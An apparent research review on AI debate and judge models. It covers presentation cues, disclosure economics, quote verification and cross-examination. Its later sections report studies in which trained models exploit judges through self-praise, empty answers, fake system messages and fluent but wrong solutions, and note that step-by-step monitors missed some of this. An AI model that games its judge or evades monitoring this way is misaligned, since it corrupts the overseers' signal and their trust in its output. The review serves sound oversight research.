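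The method fits debates with assigned sides less well, because the debater can't change whether its claim is true. Bechavod and colleagues state that their result covers genuine effort, such as studying for an exam. Cheating would not show which features matter, since it doesn't change how much the student knows. With assigned sides, using the method would correctly show that no feature of the debate affects whether the claim is true, but this doesn't tell the judge which features are good evidence that it is.

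Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a decision-maker who already knows which features cause the outcome. In their example, income affects whether someone repays a loan, while education is only correlated with repayment because both depend on social background. A bank that rewards education will attract applicants who put their effort into education and still default. If the bank looks only at income, it can eventually make no errors, because applicants it would have turned away raise their incomes and then repay. The proof assumes that unobserved factors make repayment uncertain only within a limited range of incomes, and that applicants are able to move out of that range. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often real cases meet those conditions.

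This result favours ignoring presentation over using it, since tone doesn't make a claim true. But when the assumptions fail, their analysis includes a loss from ignoring features that help prediction. Accepting that loss is probably worthwhile when debaters train against the judge for thousands of rounds, but it could well be a mistake when they never learn what the judge likes.

### Rules that change or that debaters cannot see

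A judge could also keep retraining while the debaters do. Once confident debaters are no longer right more often than others, a judge that keeps training on recent debates with known answers will stop favouring them. In the worked example, the cue does no harm until dishonest debaters show it more than about 56% of the time, so a judge that drops it before then never does worse than one that relies on content alone. The debaters will then gradually adopt whatever the judge favours next. Presentation therefore helps in the long run only if the judge adjusts to each change before most dishonest debaters have made it.

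Shavit and colleagues describe a 2020 proof by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining converges to a nearly optimal rule under certain mathematical conditions. One condition is smoothness, which roughly means that a small change in the rule produces only a small change in behaviour. Debaters would violate it if they all adopted a cue as soon as doing so benefited them on balance. Shavit and colleagues also note that, in Frankel and Kartik's setting, a decision-maker who commits to underusing the data can be more accurate than one who has retrained until the rule stops changing. In the example above, if a judge that follows the cue 40% of the time is retrained, it will learn to follow the cue more, because the cue is still informative. Debaters will then start imitating it, which the commitment had prevented.

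The online post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes an experiment that builds on the 2018 digit game and retrains judges on the current agents' choices. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate stayed about the same. With retrained judges, the two were about equally effective, which suggests that much of consultancy's weakness in this game came from freezing the judge. The result is encouraging about retraining in general, but retraining required the correct labels, and the agents only chose which parts of an image to reveal, so they had no style to vary. A judge of verbal debates might be slower to notice a change in style.

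Researchers could also keep the rule secret, although training debaters on it would gradually reveal it. Shavit and colleagues point out that decision-makers usually keep rules secret to prevent gaming, and argue that publishing a rule can help when people respond by actually improving. A debater with an assigned side can't improve its claim, so the usual reason for secrecy still applies. Secrecy is more promising when the judge's verdicts are never used as rewards. Researchers could keep a cue out of training and use it only to audit finished debaters, which would have had no incentive to imitate it. But if they retrain every model that fails the audit until one passes, the audit also rewards imitating the cue, though more slowly.

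A judge can randomise a rule and still make it public. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, let the decision-maker publish a chance of acceptance for each set of features instead of a definite yes or no, and argue that random rules can be more accurate than deterministic ones. A judge who follows the cue in a random 40% of the debates where it could decide the verdict is using such a rule. Randomness helps when it makes the average gain too small to justify the effort of adding the cue. If adding the cue takes no effort, randomness doesn't help much, since a debater trained on thousands of verdicts responds to the average. If a judge picks one of ten cues at random for each debate, a debater can learn to show all ten. Rewarding length in a random half of the debates and penalising it equally in the other half removes the incentive to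 write more, but the judge then gets no information from length.

### Panels of judges

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues describe how dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which they call judge hacking. They argue on theoretical grounds that a jury might reduce this risk if its members have different weaknesses. This account follows the summary by Carro and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

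How well a panel resists a cue depends heavily on the diversity of its judges. Suppose that a cue sways each judge with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. It then sways a majority of three judges 21.6% of the time and a majority of seven judges 12.6% of the time. If the judges all share the same weakness, the cue sways either all of them or none, so it succeeds 30% of the time for a panel of any size. A larger panel can also make things worse. If debaters learn during training to use a cue that sways each judge with a probability of 0.6, it sways a majority of three 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71% of the time.

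Carro and colleagues tested panels in debates about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements, one true and one false. People chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help. The researchers then grouped the judgments they had already collected and calculated how each group would have voted. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

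Most of that rise seems to come from reading the debate, not from voting. In the pooled data, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so weighted voting may have added only about four points. Discussion didn't help people who had already read the debate. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Among language-model judges, no method of combining judgments significantly improved group accuracy. With weighted voting, the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.5% to 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. These panels had an unusual handicap because the researchers had instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the topic, and those judges were the majority in half of the panels.

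Diversity did help when the models deliberated. In seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of copies of one model got slightly worse. In three-judge panels of copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, and the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. With three different models, judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected the wrong one 25.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which mattered, and they didn't test voting by diverse panels.

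The experiment did not test trained imitation, because the debaters never trained on the panels' verdicts and so had no chance to find a style that worked on most of the judges at once. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that robustness hold in the worst case, against any claim a debater could choose to make. But the experiment measured average accuracy on statements that the researchers had written in advance.

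Different language models may still share weaknesses as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studies answer grading rather than debate, reports that juries taking the median verdict of three or four judges didn't reliably beat the best single judge on any of its datasets. In 82 of 83 cases that a judge model called Jev had got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three other language models, from different companies, was the same wrong answer. Some of those cases may be mistakes in the answer key, but a debater who found a way to produce such judging errors would gain almost as much from a jury as from a single judge.

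A diverse panel might reach the right verdict and still train its debaters to use a cue, depending on how its votes are turned into a reward. If the reward is the share of votes won, as in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a cue that persuades one judge raises the debater's reward even when the majority doesn't change. Rewarding only the majority verdict would avoid some of this, although debaters would then learn less from each debate.

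## The argument for checks on content

A debater can adopt any tone, but it can't quote a sentence that its source doesn't contain. Suppose a harbour log records that a ship sailed on Thursday, and both debaters have learned that the judge trusts log entries. The debater defending Thursday can quote the entry. Its opponent, defending Wednesday, would gain just as much from a supporting entry, but none exists, even if training makes that debater more fluent and better at finding entries that sound helpful.

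The imitation argument therefore fails at its second step, which assumed that whatever the judge favours is equally easy for both debaters to produce. A judge can announce a rule about evidence, apply it in every debate and still learn something from it. How much the judge learns depends on conditions that economists worked out long before the first AI debates.

### Why silence counts against a sender

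Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who can hide the truth but can't lie about it. In one example, the seller offers closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may label the box with any true statement, such as "at least three apples", or leave the label blank.

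A seller with a full box will say so, because buyers pay more for more apples. A blank label therefore can't mean a full box. A seller with 99 apples then also gains by saying so, since buyers would otherwise value that box the same as worse ones, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. Buyers therefore read every label as pessimistically as its wording allows. "At least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven", and a blank label means an empty box. The seller gains nothing by being vague, even with no rival to point out the omission.

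Grossman assumes that making the statement costs nothing and that anyone can verify it for free after the sale. A diamond's weight fits these conditions, because the seller can promise to take the stone back if an independent party finds it lighter than stated. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" can't be verified this way, because it isn't clear what "best" means. The doctor's research on ulcers might be better evidence, but Grossman points out that explaining it to a patient might take four years of medical training. A weak judge of a strong debater is often in the patient's position, because the judge may be unable to follow the best evidence.

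Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has on a product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom has to rule out another outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful, so he requires the buyer to act on any report that bears on the decision. This requirement is reasonable for verified data, which, unlike tone, stays informative after the salesman has adapted to the buyer.

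Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. A debate judge usually can't tell, but can partly make up for this by asking for something specific. If a debater has read the whole log and won't quote the entry for Wednesday, the judge can reasonably conclude that the entry doesn't help its case.

That conclusion is weaker when the debater may have nothing to quote. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose information about a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found low quality or learned nothing.

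Suppose, for illustration, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that no false claim has a supporting passage. If 80% of true claims have one, a debater's failure to quote anything lowers the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 17%. If only 20% of true claims have one, the chance falls only to 44%. A missing quotation is therefore strong evidence against a claim about departures that a log was supposed to record, but much weaker evidence against a claim about a fictional character's motives, which the author may never have spelled out.

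### Opposed debaters and a naive judge

Drawing conclusions from silence takes some sophistication, because the judge has to consider what the debater would have shown if it could. Some judges will take every quote at face value. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine whether competition between people who supply verifiable information can make up for such a judge's lack of sophistication. When the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, as with the apples. When the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

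Debaters with assigned sides never want to hide the same thing, because whatever one would like to hide helps the other. Two salesmen on commission in the same shop, by contrast, would both like to hide a defect from the customer. Suppose the debate is about which day a ship sailed, and the log reads "Departure Wednesday postponed for fog; sailed Thursday, 6 p.m." One debater quotes "Departure Wednesday", and a naive judge believes it. The opponent then quotes the whole line, and the judge gets the right answer without having been suspicious of the short quote.

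For this to work, the opponent has to know the missing fact, be able to prove it and have room to do so. Debaters who have read the same text usually know the fact, but a critic examining a stronger model's proof may not. The debaters' interests also have to be opposed in practice. In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, both models could win or both could lose, so a critic could sometimes do well by leaving a flaw unmentioned. This makes the guarantee weaker than in a contest with one winner.

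### When the judge can check only part of the evidence

A judge rarely has time to check everything. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this problem in 2001 and 2004. In their 2004 model, a speaker makes a request, and whether the listener should grant it depends on two values that only the speaker knows. The listener can check just one of them.

For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if they add up to at least 1. The speaker will show the higher value. If the listener grants the request whenever that value is at least one half, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to two thirds compensates for the speaker's choice of which value to show and reduces the error rate to one in six, the best the listener can do. That rate already accounts for gaming, because it assumes the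 speaker knows the rule and does everything possible to satisfy it.

The 2001 model has two speakers and five facts. Each fact is equally likely to favour either speaker, and the right decision goes to whoever has at least three. The listener has time to hear only two facts. If one speaker argues alone and wins by showing any two favourable facts, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, because a speaker with exactly two wins but should lose. The listener can reduce this to 4 cases by accepting only two of the first three facts, or the fourth and fifth together. Every speaker with at least three favourable facts has such a pair, but most speakers with only two don't.

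A debate does slightly better, with errors in 3 cases. One speaker shows a fact and the other replies with one, but the listener has decided in advance which replies count. Suppose only fact 2 counts as an answer to fact 1. If the second speaker replies to fact 1 with anything else, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours the first speaker, without seeing it. A debate judge might get a similar benefit by insisting that a reply address the claim under dispute. But the listener in this model knows what all five facts are about and how they combine, which a judge of a difficult debate often won't.

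### How a program verifies a quote

In debates about science-fiction stories, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a program to check quotations. The debaters could read the story, which had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the judge couldn't. The check had four steps:

1. A debater writes an argument and puts tags around any words it presents as a quotation.
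2. A program looks for those words in the story.
3. If they directly match part of the story, the program labels the quote as verified. Otherwise, it labels the quote as unverified.
4. The judge reads the argument with these labels, having been told to trust only verified quotes.

Each debater had 150 words per argument over three rounds, so a long quote left little room to explain why it mattered.

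Confident writing doesn't affect the second step, because an invented sentence won't match the story. But a match shows only that the words are in the source. The character who speaks them may be lying or may take them back in the next sentence, or the words may be irrelevant to the question. "Departure Wednesday" would pass the check. A strict program can also be unfair to honest debaters. If it requires an exact match, a debater that miscopies one word gets the same label as one that invented the whole line.

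### Why counting quotes doesn't work

Suppose six passages in a text support the true answer, two can be made to look like support for the false one, and many others are irrelevant. Each debater may submit up to ten quotes, and the program verifies them all.

If the judge counts verified quotes, both debaters will submit ten and tie. The honest debater will use six relevant passages and add four irrelevant ones, while the dishonest debater will use two and add eight. If the judge instead checks whether each quote bears on the question, the honest debater leads six to two, and the dishonest one can't close the gap by adding more irrelevant quotes.

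Limiting the number of quotes to stop the padding can also hide how much more evidence the honest debater has. If each debater can submit only two, the honest one has to leave out four good passages, and the judge sees two against two. Milgrom analyses a similar limit, on a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better. The judge could still break the tie if the honest debater's best two passages were clearly stronger. Otherwise the limit has to be higher than the number of passages that can be made to support the false answer, and the judge doesn't know that number.

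| How the judge decides | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Counts verified quotes, up to ten each | 10 | 10 |
| Counts relevant quotes, up to ten each | 6 | 2 |
| Counts relevant quotes, up to two each | 2 | 2 |

Counting quotes is itself a fixed cue rule. Each quote shows that certain words are in the text, but a debater can add quotes without proving anything more about the question. Before training, debaters might have quoted only passages that seemed to help them, leaving one side with six quotes and the other with two. Once the judge rewards a higher count, both sides have a reason to add quotes whether or not they support their case.

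Checking relevance is better, but only if the judge can do it reliably on the quotes that debaters choose. Suppose the text has 200 irrelevant passages and the judge correctly rejects 95% of them. The judge mistakes the other ten for relevant, and a debater that has learned to recognise those ten can use eight to fill its spare places. The honest debater can add four of them too, so the judge again sees ten against ten. The check therefore depends on the judge's false-positive rate on quotes picked by a trained debater, which may be far higher than the rate on quotes picked at random.

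An honest opponent could point out that quotes are irrelevant, but refuting eight of them within a 150-word limit would leave it little space for its own evidence.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Checking a quote against a source doesn't help when the dispute is over what a debater means. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem at OpenAI, where they and their colleagues held debates between people in the second half of 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Early free-text debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or respond with another question.

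The researchers then made the debaters focus on one part of the argument at a time. This made evasion harder, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous terms. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice and the air inside it and sometimes only the ice, depending on which part of the argument the opponent had attacked.

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 account also has a simpler example about prime numbers. A debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), arguing that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If the opponent points this out, the debater can say that "between 5 and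 10" was never meant to include 5. No single definition of "between" supports the whole argument, but a judge who reads only the current exchange may not notice that the definition has changed.

An opponent could explain this trick because the numbers are small and familiar. If the trick relies on an unfamiliar concept, the explanation may be too long for the judge to read. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters have to use short, imprecise descriptions too.

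Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't choose its definition to fit the attack. The questions and answers stay out of the main debate unless a debater quotes them, which saves the judge time.

Suppose the opponent asks an earlier copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the claim about two primes is false. If it answers yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If several copies that can't communicate give different answers, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge.

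The copy could refuse to answer, but the opponent could quote the refusal too. Barnes and Christiano argue that a debater that won't say whether it accepts a claim shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. Before cross-examination was introduced, a debater could answer vaguely and choose its position later without penalty, but now a vague answer can make part of its argument unusable.

Theory also suggests that cross-examination should help. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters can help a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after a very long time. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, too long for any transcript the judge could read. The dishonest debater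 has to commit to every detail of such a solution at the start, and its opponent can ask about whichever detail exposes the error.

The proof assumes that the debaters are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict what its opponent's copies will say. Real debaters may not know each other this well, and both may fail to find the flaw in a very long argument. Questioning could also hurt an honest debater if the opponent asked about something so obscure that two honest copies would answer differently. The judge still has to decide whether two answers conflict or only use different words.

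People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and Christiano proposed two substitutes to use in human debates. In the first, if a debater's answer surprises their opponent, the two go back to the earlier round, agree on an answer and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In the second, which they hadn't tested, a teammate who had left the room answers the same question using only notes from before the disputed exchange.

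### Are content checks the only stable incentive?

The strong version of the argument is that only content checks give debaters incentives that stay useful once they have fully adapted to the judge. The accuracy formula from the earlier worked example shows what this requires. Let *h* and *d* now be the shares of honest and dishonest debaters who can pass a check after training, with the judge's accuracy on the remaining content still at 65%.

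With a cue that anyone can copy, both shares reach 100%. With a content check, *h* can't exceed the share of true claims with suitable evidence, and *d* can't exceed the share of false claims with evidence that the judge would accept. If these shares are 80% and 10%, the judge's accuracy settles at about 89%. If *d* rises above about 68%, the judge would do better without the check. In this example, the check therefore has to catch at least about a third of the false arguments that debaters make after training, not just the ones they make before it.

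"Only" is too strong if it covers every presentation cue, since a cue that is harder for liars to use than for honest debaters can also stay informative. "Stable" may also be too strong for cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano warned that a debater might benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent while still coordinating with its own copies. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, somewhat like rock-paper-scissors in which a player has to surprise the other team and match a teammate at the same time. If so, cross-examination could reduce the reward for lying without the debaters' behaviour ever settling in training.

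The strong claim also depends on the judge assessing content without being influenced by presentation. A program can check that a quote matches its source, but the judge usually has to decide whether the quote is relevant, whether two answers contradict each other and whether a reply meets an objection. If presentation influences those decisions, training will reward it. For instance, a quote may seem more relevant when a debater introduces it with "this settles the matter". The judge is then still following a cue rule while believing that the verdict rests on evidence.

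To make judging easier, Barnes and Christiano told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept any claim that both sides agreed on, and rule against a debater if there was compelling evidence that it had lied. They wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The assumption will often be false early in training, when both debaters may mislead the judge. Barnes and Christiano argued that this wouldn't change which strategy is best, but they worried that a judge who prefers complete honesty might not reliably reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest. Training could then fail to find the honest strategy even if it would win.

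A designer could reduce the influence of presentation on the relevance check by giving a second judge only the question, the verified quote and the paragraph around it. This judge wouldn't see the debater's commentary or know which side had chosen the quote. But debaters could still learn which passages the second judge tends to misread, and quote those.

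## What happens when a judge rewards, penalises or blocks a cue

Researchers can test the imitation argument without a debate by having one model answer questions alone and training it on a judge model's scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used this setup in 2026 as a baseline for their debates, and other researchers have used it to study what a model learns from a judge's mistakes. If the model doesn't learn to imitate in this setup, the worry about debaters is probably exaggerated. If it does, debate has the same problem unless the opponent somehow counteracts it.

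### Planting a cue in the judge

An ordinary judge has several biases at once, and often nobody knows how good the answers really are. When scores go up during training, it's therefore hard to tell whether the model has improved or has found something the judge likes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. One judge grades each answer against a list of requirements. Another only looks for a particular cue and adds a bonus if it finds it:

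reward = quality score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer shows the cue, otherwise 0).

The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see which one the model was earning.

Wang and colleagues tried four cues: particular words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise for the model's own answer, and a fixed layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one cue at a time, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned the cue, and its total reward kept rising while its quality score levelled off or fell. In the other two, it never learned to add good wishes in the instruction-following tasks or to use the fixed layout in the health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these cues too rarely in those runs for training to reinforce them, and that it might have learned them with many more training steps.

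The bonus for self-praise also made the model's answers worse on separate benchmarks. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the quality score alone, and 23.7 after training with the bonus. On a health benchmark, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Other cues did less damage. With a bonus for particular words, the health score still rose, to 44.4, but only about a third as much as it did without a bonus.

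The model picked up cues sooner if they tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 training steps, before the model had started exploiting anything. They used an odds ratio for each cue, which is above 1 if the cue is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones and below 1 if it is less common.

| Task | Cue | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
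|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the model exploited the cue earlier when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforces a cue along with the good answers it appears in. This is a problem for a judge, who has most reason to trust a cue that accompanies good answers. But there are only three runs per task, and even at the highest ratio, 1.09, the cue was barely associated with quality. It isn't clear how quickly a model would learn a strongly informative cue.

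Once the model had discovered a cue, the share of its answers showing that cue rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, except in the run with the fixed layout. The layout was harder to produce. When asked for each cue, the untrained model produced the words every time, the good wishes and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, and the layout only 66% of the time. So difficulty slows imitation, but it doesn't make the cue informative, because the layout is presumably no harder to put on a wrong answer than on a right one. Spence's argument requires a cue that is harder for dishonest debaters to produce than for honest ones.

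The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. The researchers repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and cues with lower odds ratios still took longer to become common. In the layout run, the cue took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus. These cues had no drawback for the model beyond the training needed to learn them, so a smaller bonus, in the spirit of Frankel and Kartik's advice, still made them worth learning.

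Wang and colleagues also tested whether other models could spot the exploitation from training logs. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones found it in all six, usually close to the right step. A single self-praising answer may just look enthusiastic, and the cue becomes obvious only when someone compares it with the model's earlier answers.

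### Which weakness a model finds first

Someone who wants to repair a real judge before training has to guess which of its unlabelled weaknesses the model will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin, shows that the model often doesn't find the worst one, which is the natural guess.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the model's only reward. Some judges accept answers with no mathematical content. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these answers, including stray symbols, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is correct, fake system messages, and the opening words of an explanation that never follows. These aren't strictly presentation cues, because they replace an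 answer instead of changing how one is presented, but they make a clean test because they clearly aren't better mathematics.

A judge's false-positive rate for one of these patterns is how often it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. The researchers measured this on 471 problems before training. But a model can't learn from a mistake that it never triggers, so they also measured how often the starting model produced each pattern. They multiplied the two to get the pattern's *exposure*:

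exposure = answers per training step × share of answers showing the pattern × false-positive rate.

Exposure is the number of times per step, out of 256 answers, that the model is initially rewarded for a pattern. In one run, the model claimed special authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted such claims on 61% of problems, for an exposure of about 3.3. The model asserted that its answer was provable, without showing any working, 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted this on 90% of problems, for an exposure of only about 1.4. The model exploited the claims of authority, even though the judge accepted the other pattern on more problems.

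On its own, this small model produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, which changed how often the model produced each pattern but not how the judge responded to it.

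They then ran 36 main training runs, 33 of them with seeded models, against seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and still passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next evaluation. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its production rate. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest production rate in only 2. In 5, it had neither.

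The model had usually collected a few hundred rewarded answers of that kind (234 to 804) before exploitation set in. This would explain why exposure predicts well. The pattern that earns rewards fastest reaches a few hundred first, and a pattern with twice the exposure gets there in roughly half the time. Lyu and colleagues also ran six further tests with just two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure was right in all six runs.

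A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how safe it was from exploitation. One judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned for grading, had 97.9% accuracy on the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the judge it was built from. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. Fine-tuning had apparently made the judge better at normal grading but much worse at rejecting a stray symbol, which it accepted on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

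The production rate is probably far higher for presentation cues, because a model doesn't need seeding to write a confident sentence or an extra paragraph. A small bias in the judge could therefore produce a large exposure. Even then, a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts answers that contain it more often than the model's other answers, and a pattern that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to spread.

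### Blocking one pattern at a time

To simulate a repair to the judge, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their 300-step runs with a rule that automatically rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model exploited the same pattern as before, because it had never used the blocked one to exploit the judge. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first. The model switched to another pattern, and exploitation started only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

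They had recorded predictions before each of these four runs. The predictions based on exposure were right for three runs, and those based on the false-positive rate were right for none. In the run where the exposure prediction was wrong, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern. It accepted 26% of the starting model's answers overall, so the pattern had little advantage over an average answer and did not spread.

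A model may also change patterns when the judge has not been repaired. In six runs across all the experiments, a second pattern became common after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Early in training, most answers fail, so any accepted pattern has an advantage. Once the first pattern fills most of the answers, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace it. The pattern that the judge accepts most often may therefore be harmless at the start of training and matter later, provided the model still produces it occasionally.

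Four runs is a small sample, and they tested single repairs rather than thorough ones. One judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it in any run. It was the smallest of the seven judges, with half a billion parameters, so resistance doesn't require a large model. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer judge that the researchers audited but didn't train against, accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems and the rest on 0.4% or fewer. Blocking all the known patterns seems feasible when each is a recognisable kind of empty answer. It seems much harder for tone, because no rule can separate an acceptable confident sentence from an unacceptable one, and blocking "clearly" leaves plenty of other ways to sound sure.

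In the three unseeded control runs, which used one of the most vulnerable judges, the model exploited no pattern within 300 steps. The seeded runs show that producing a pattern more often can lead the model to exploit it, but they don't show how often these patterns would arise in ordinary training. All the results come from one small model doing mathematics, and a larger one may find weaknesses outside the 14 kinds.

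Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about one answer in five, so an accepted empty answer was often the only success in its group of eight. On easy problems they accepted nearly two in three, so an accepted empty answer scored less far above the average. Lyu and colleagues calculate that GRPO reinforced each accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. If it explains most of it, debate is more at risk, because people want to use debate for questions that models find hard.

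### Answers that convince without being right

The judges in that experiment had the correct answer, which nobody has in a debate. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, against judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge.

The judge accepted more answers after training than before in all 11 combinations where Wang logged acceptance. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. The table shows some of these combinations, with the judges' sizes in billions of parameters.

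| Model | Judge | Correct, before and after 150 steps | Accepted by the judge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |

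To check whether these models could learn more mathematics in 150 steps, Haosen Wang used the same recipe with actual correctness as the reward. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no gain, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. However, the judges did cause its decline, since its accuracy didn't fall under the true reward.

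The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them, not empty patterns. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model works out each number correctly but gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepts it. Training had made answers that looked like good solutions more common, whether or not they were good. Haosen Wang didn't isolate which features the judges were responding to, so the experiment doesn't show imitation of a particular cue. It does show that a judge's approval can diverge from the truth even when the answers contain no tricks that a filter could catch.

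It also measures a suspected weakness of content checks, which is that a judge makes far more mistakes on a trained debater's arguments than on ordinary ones. Haosen Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. At that threshold, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong solutions before training and 86% in steps 101 to 150. The 7B judge's rate rose from 16% to 47%. A designer who tested either judge only on answers from before training would have badly overestimated its reliability.

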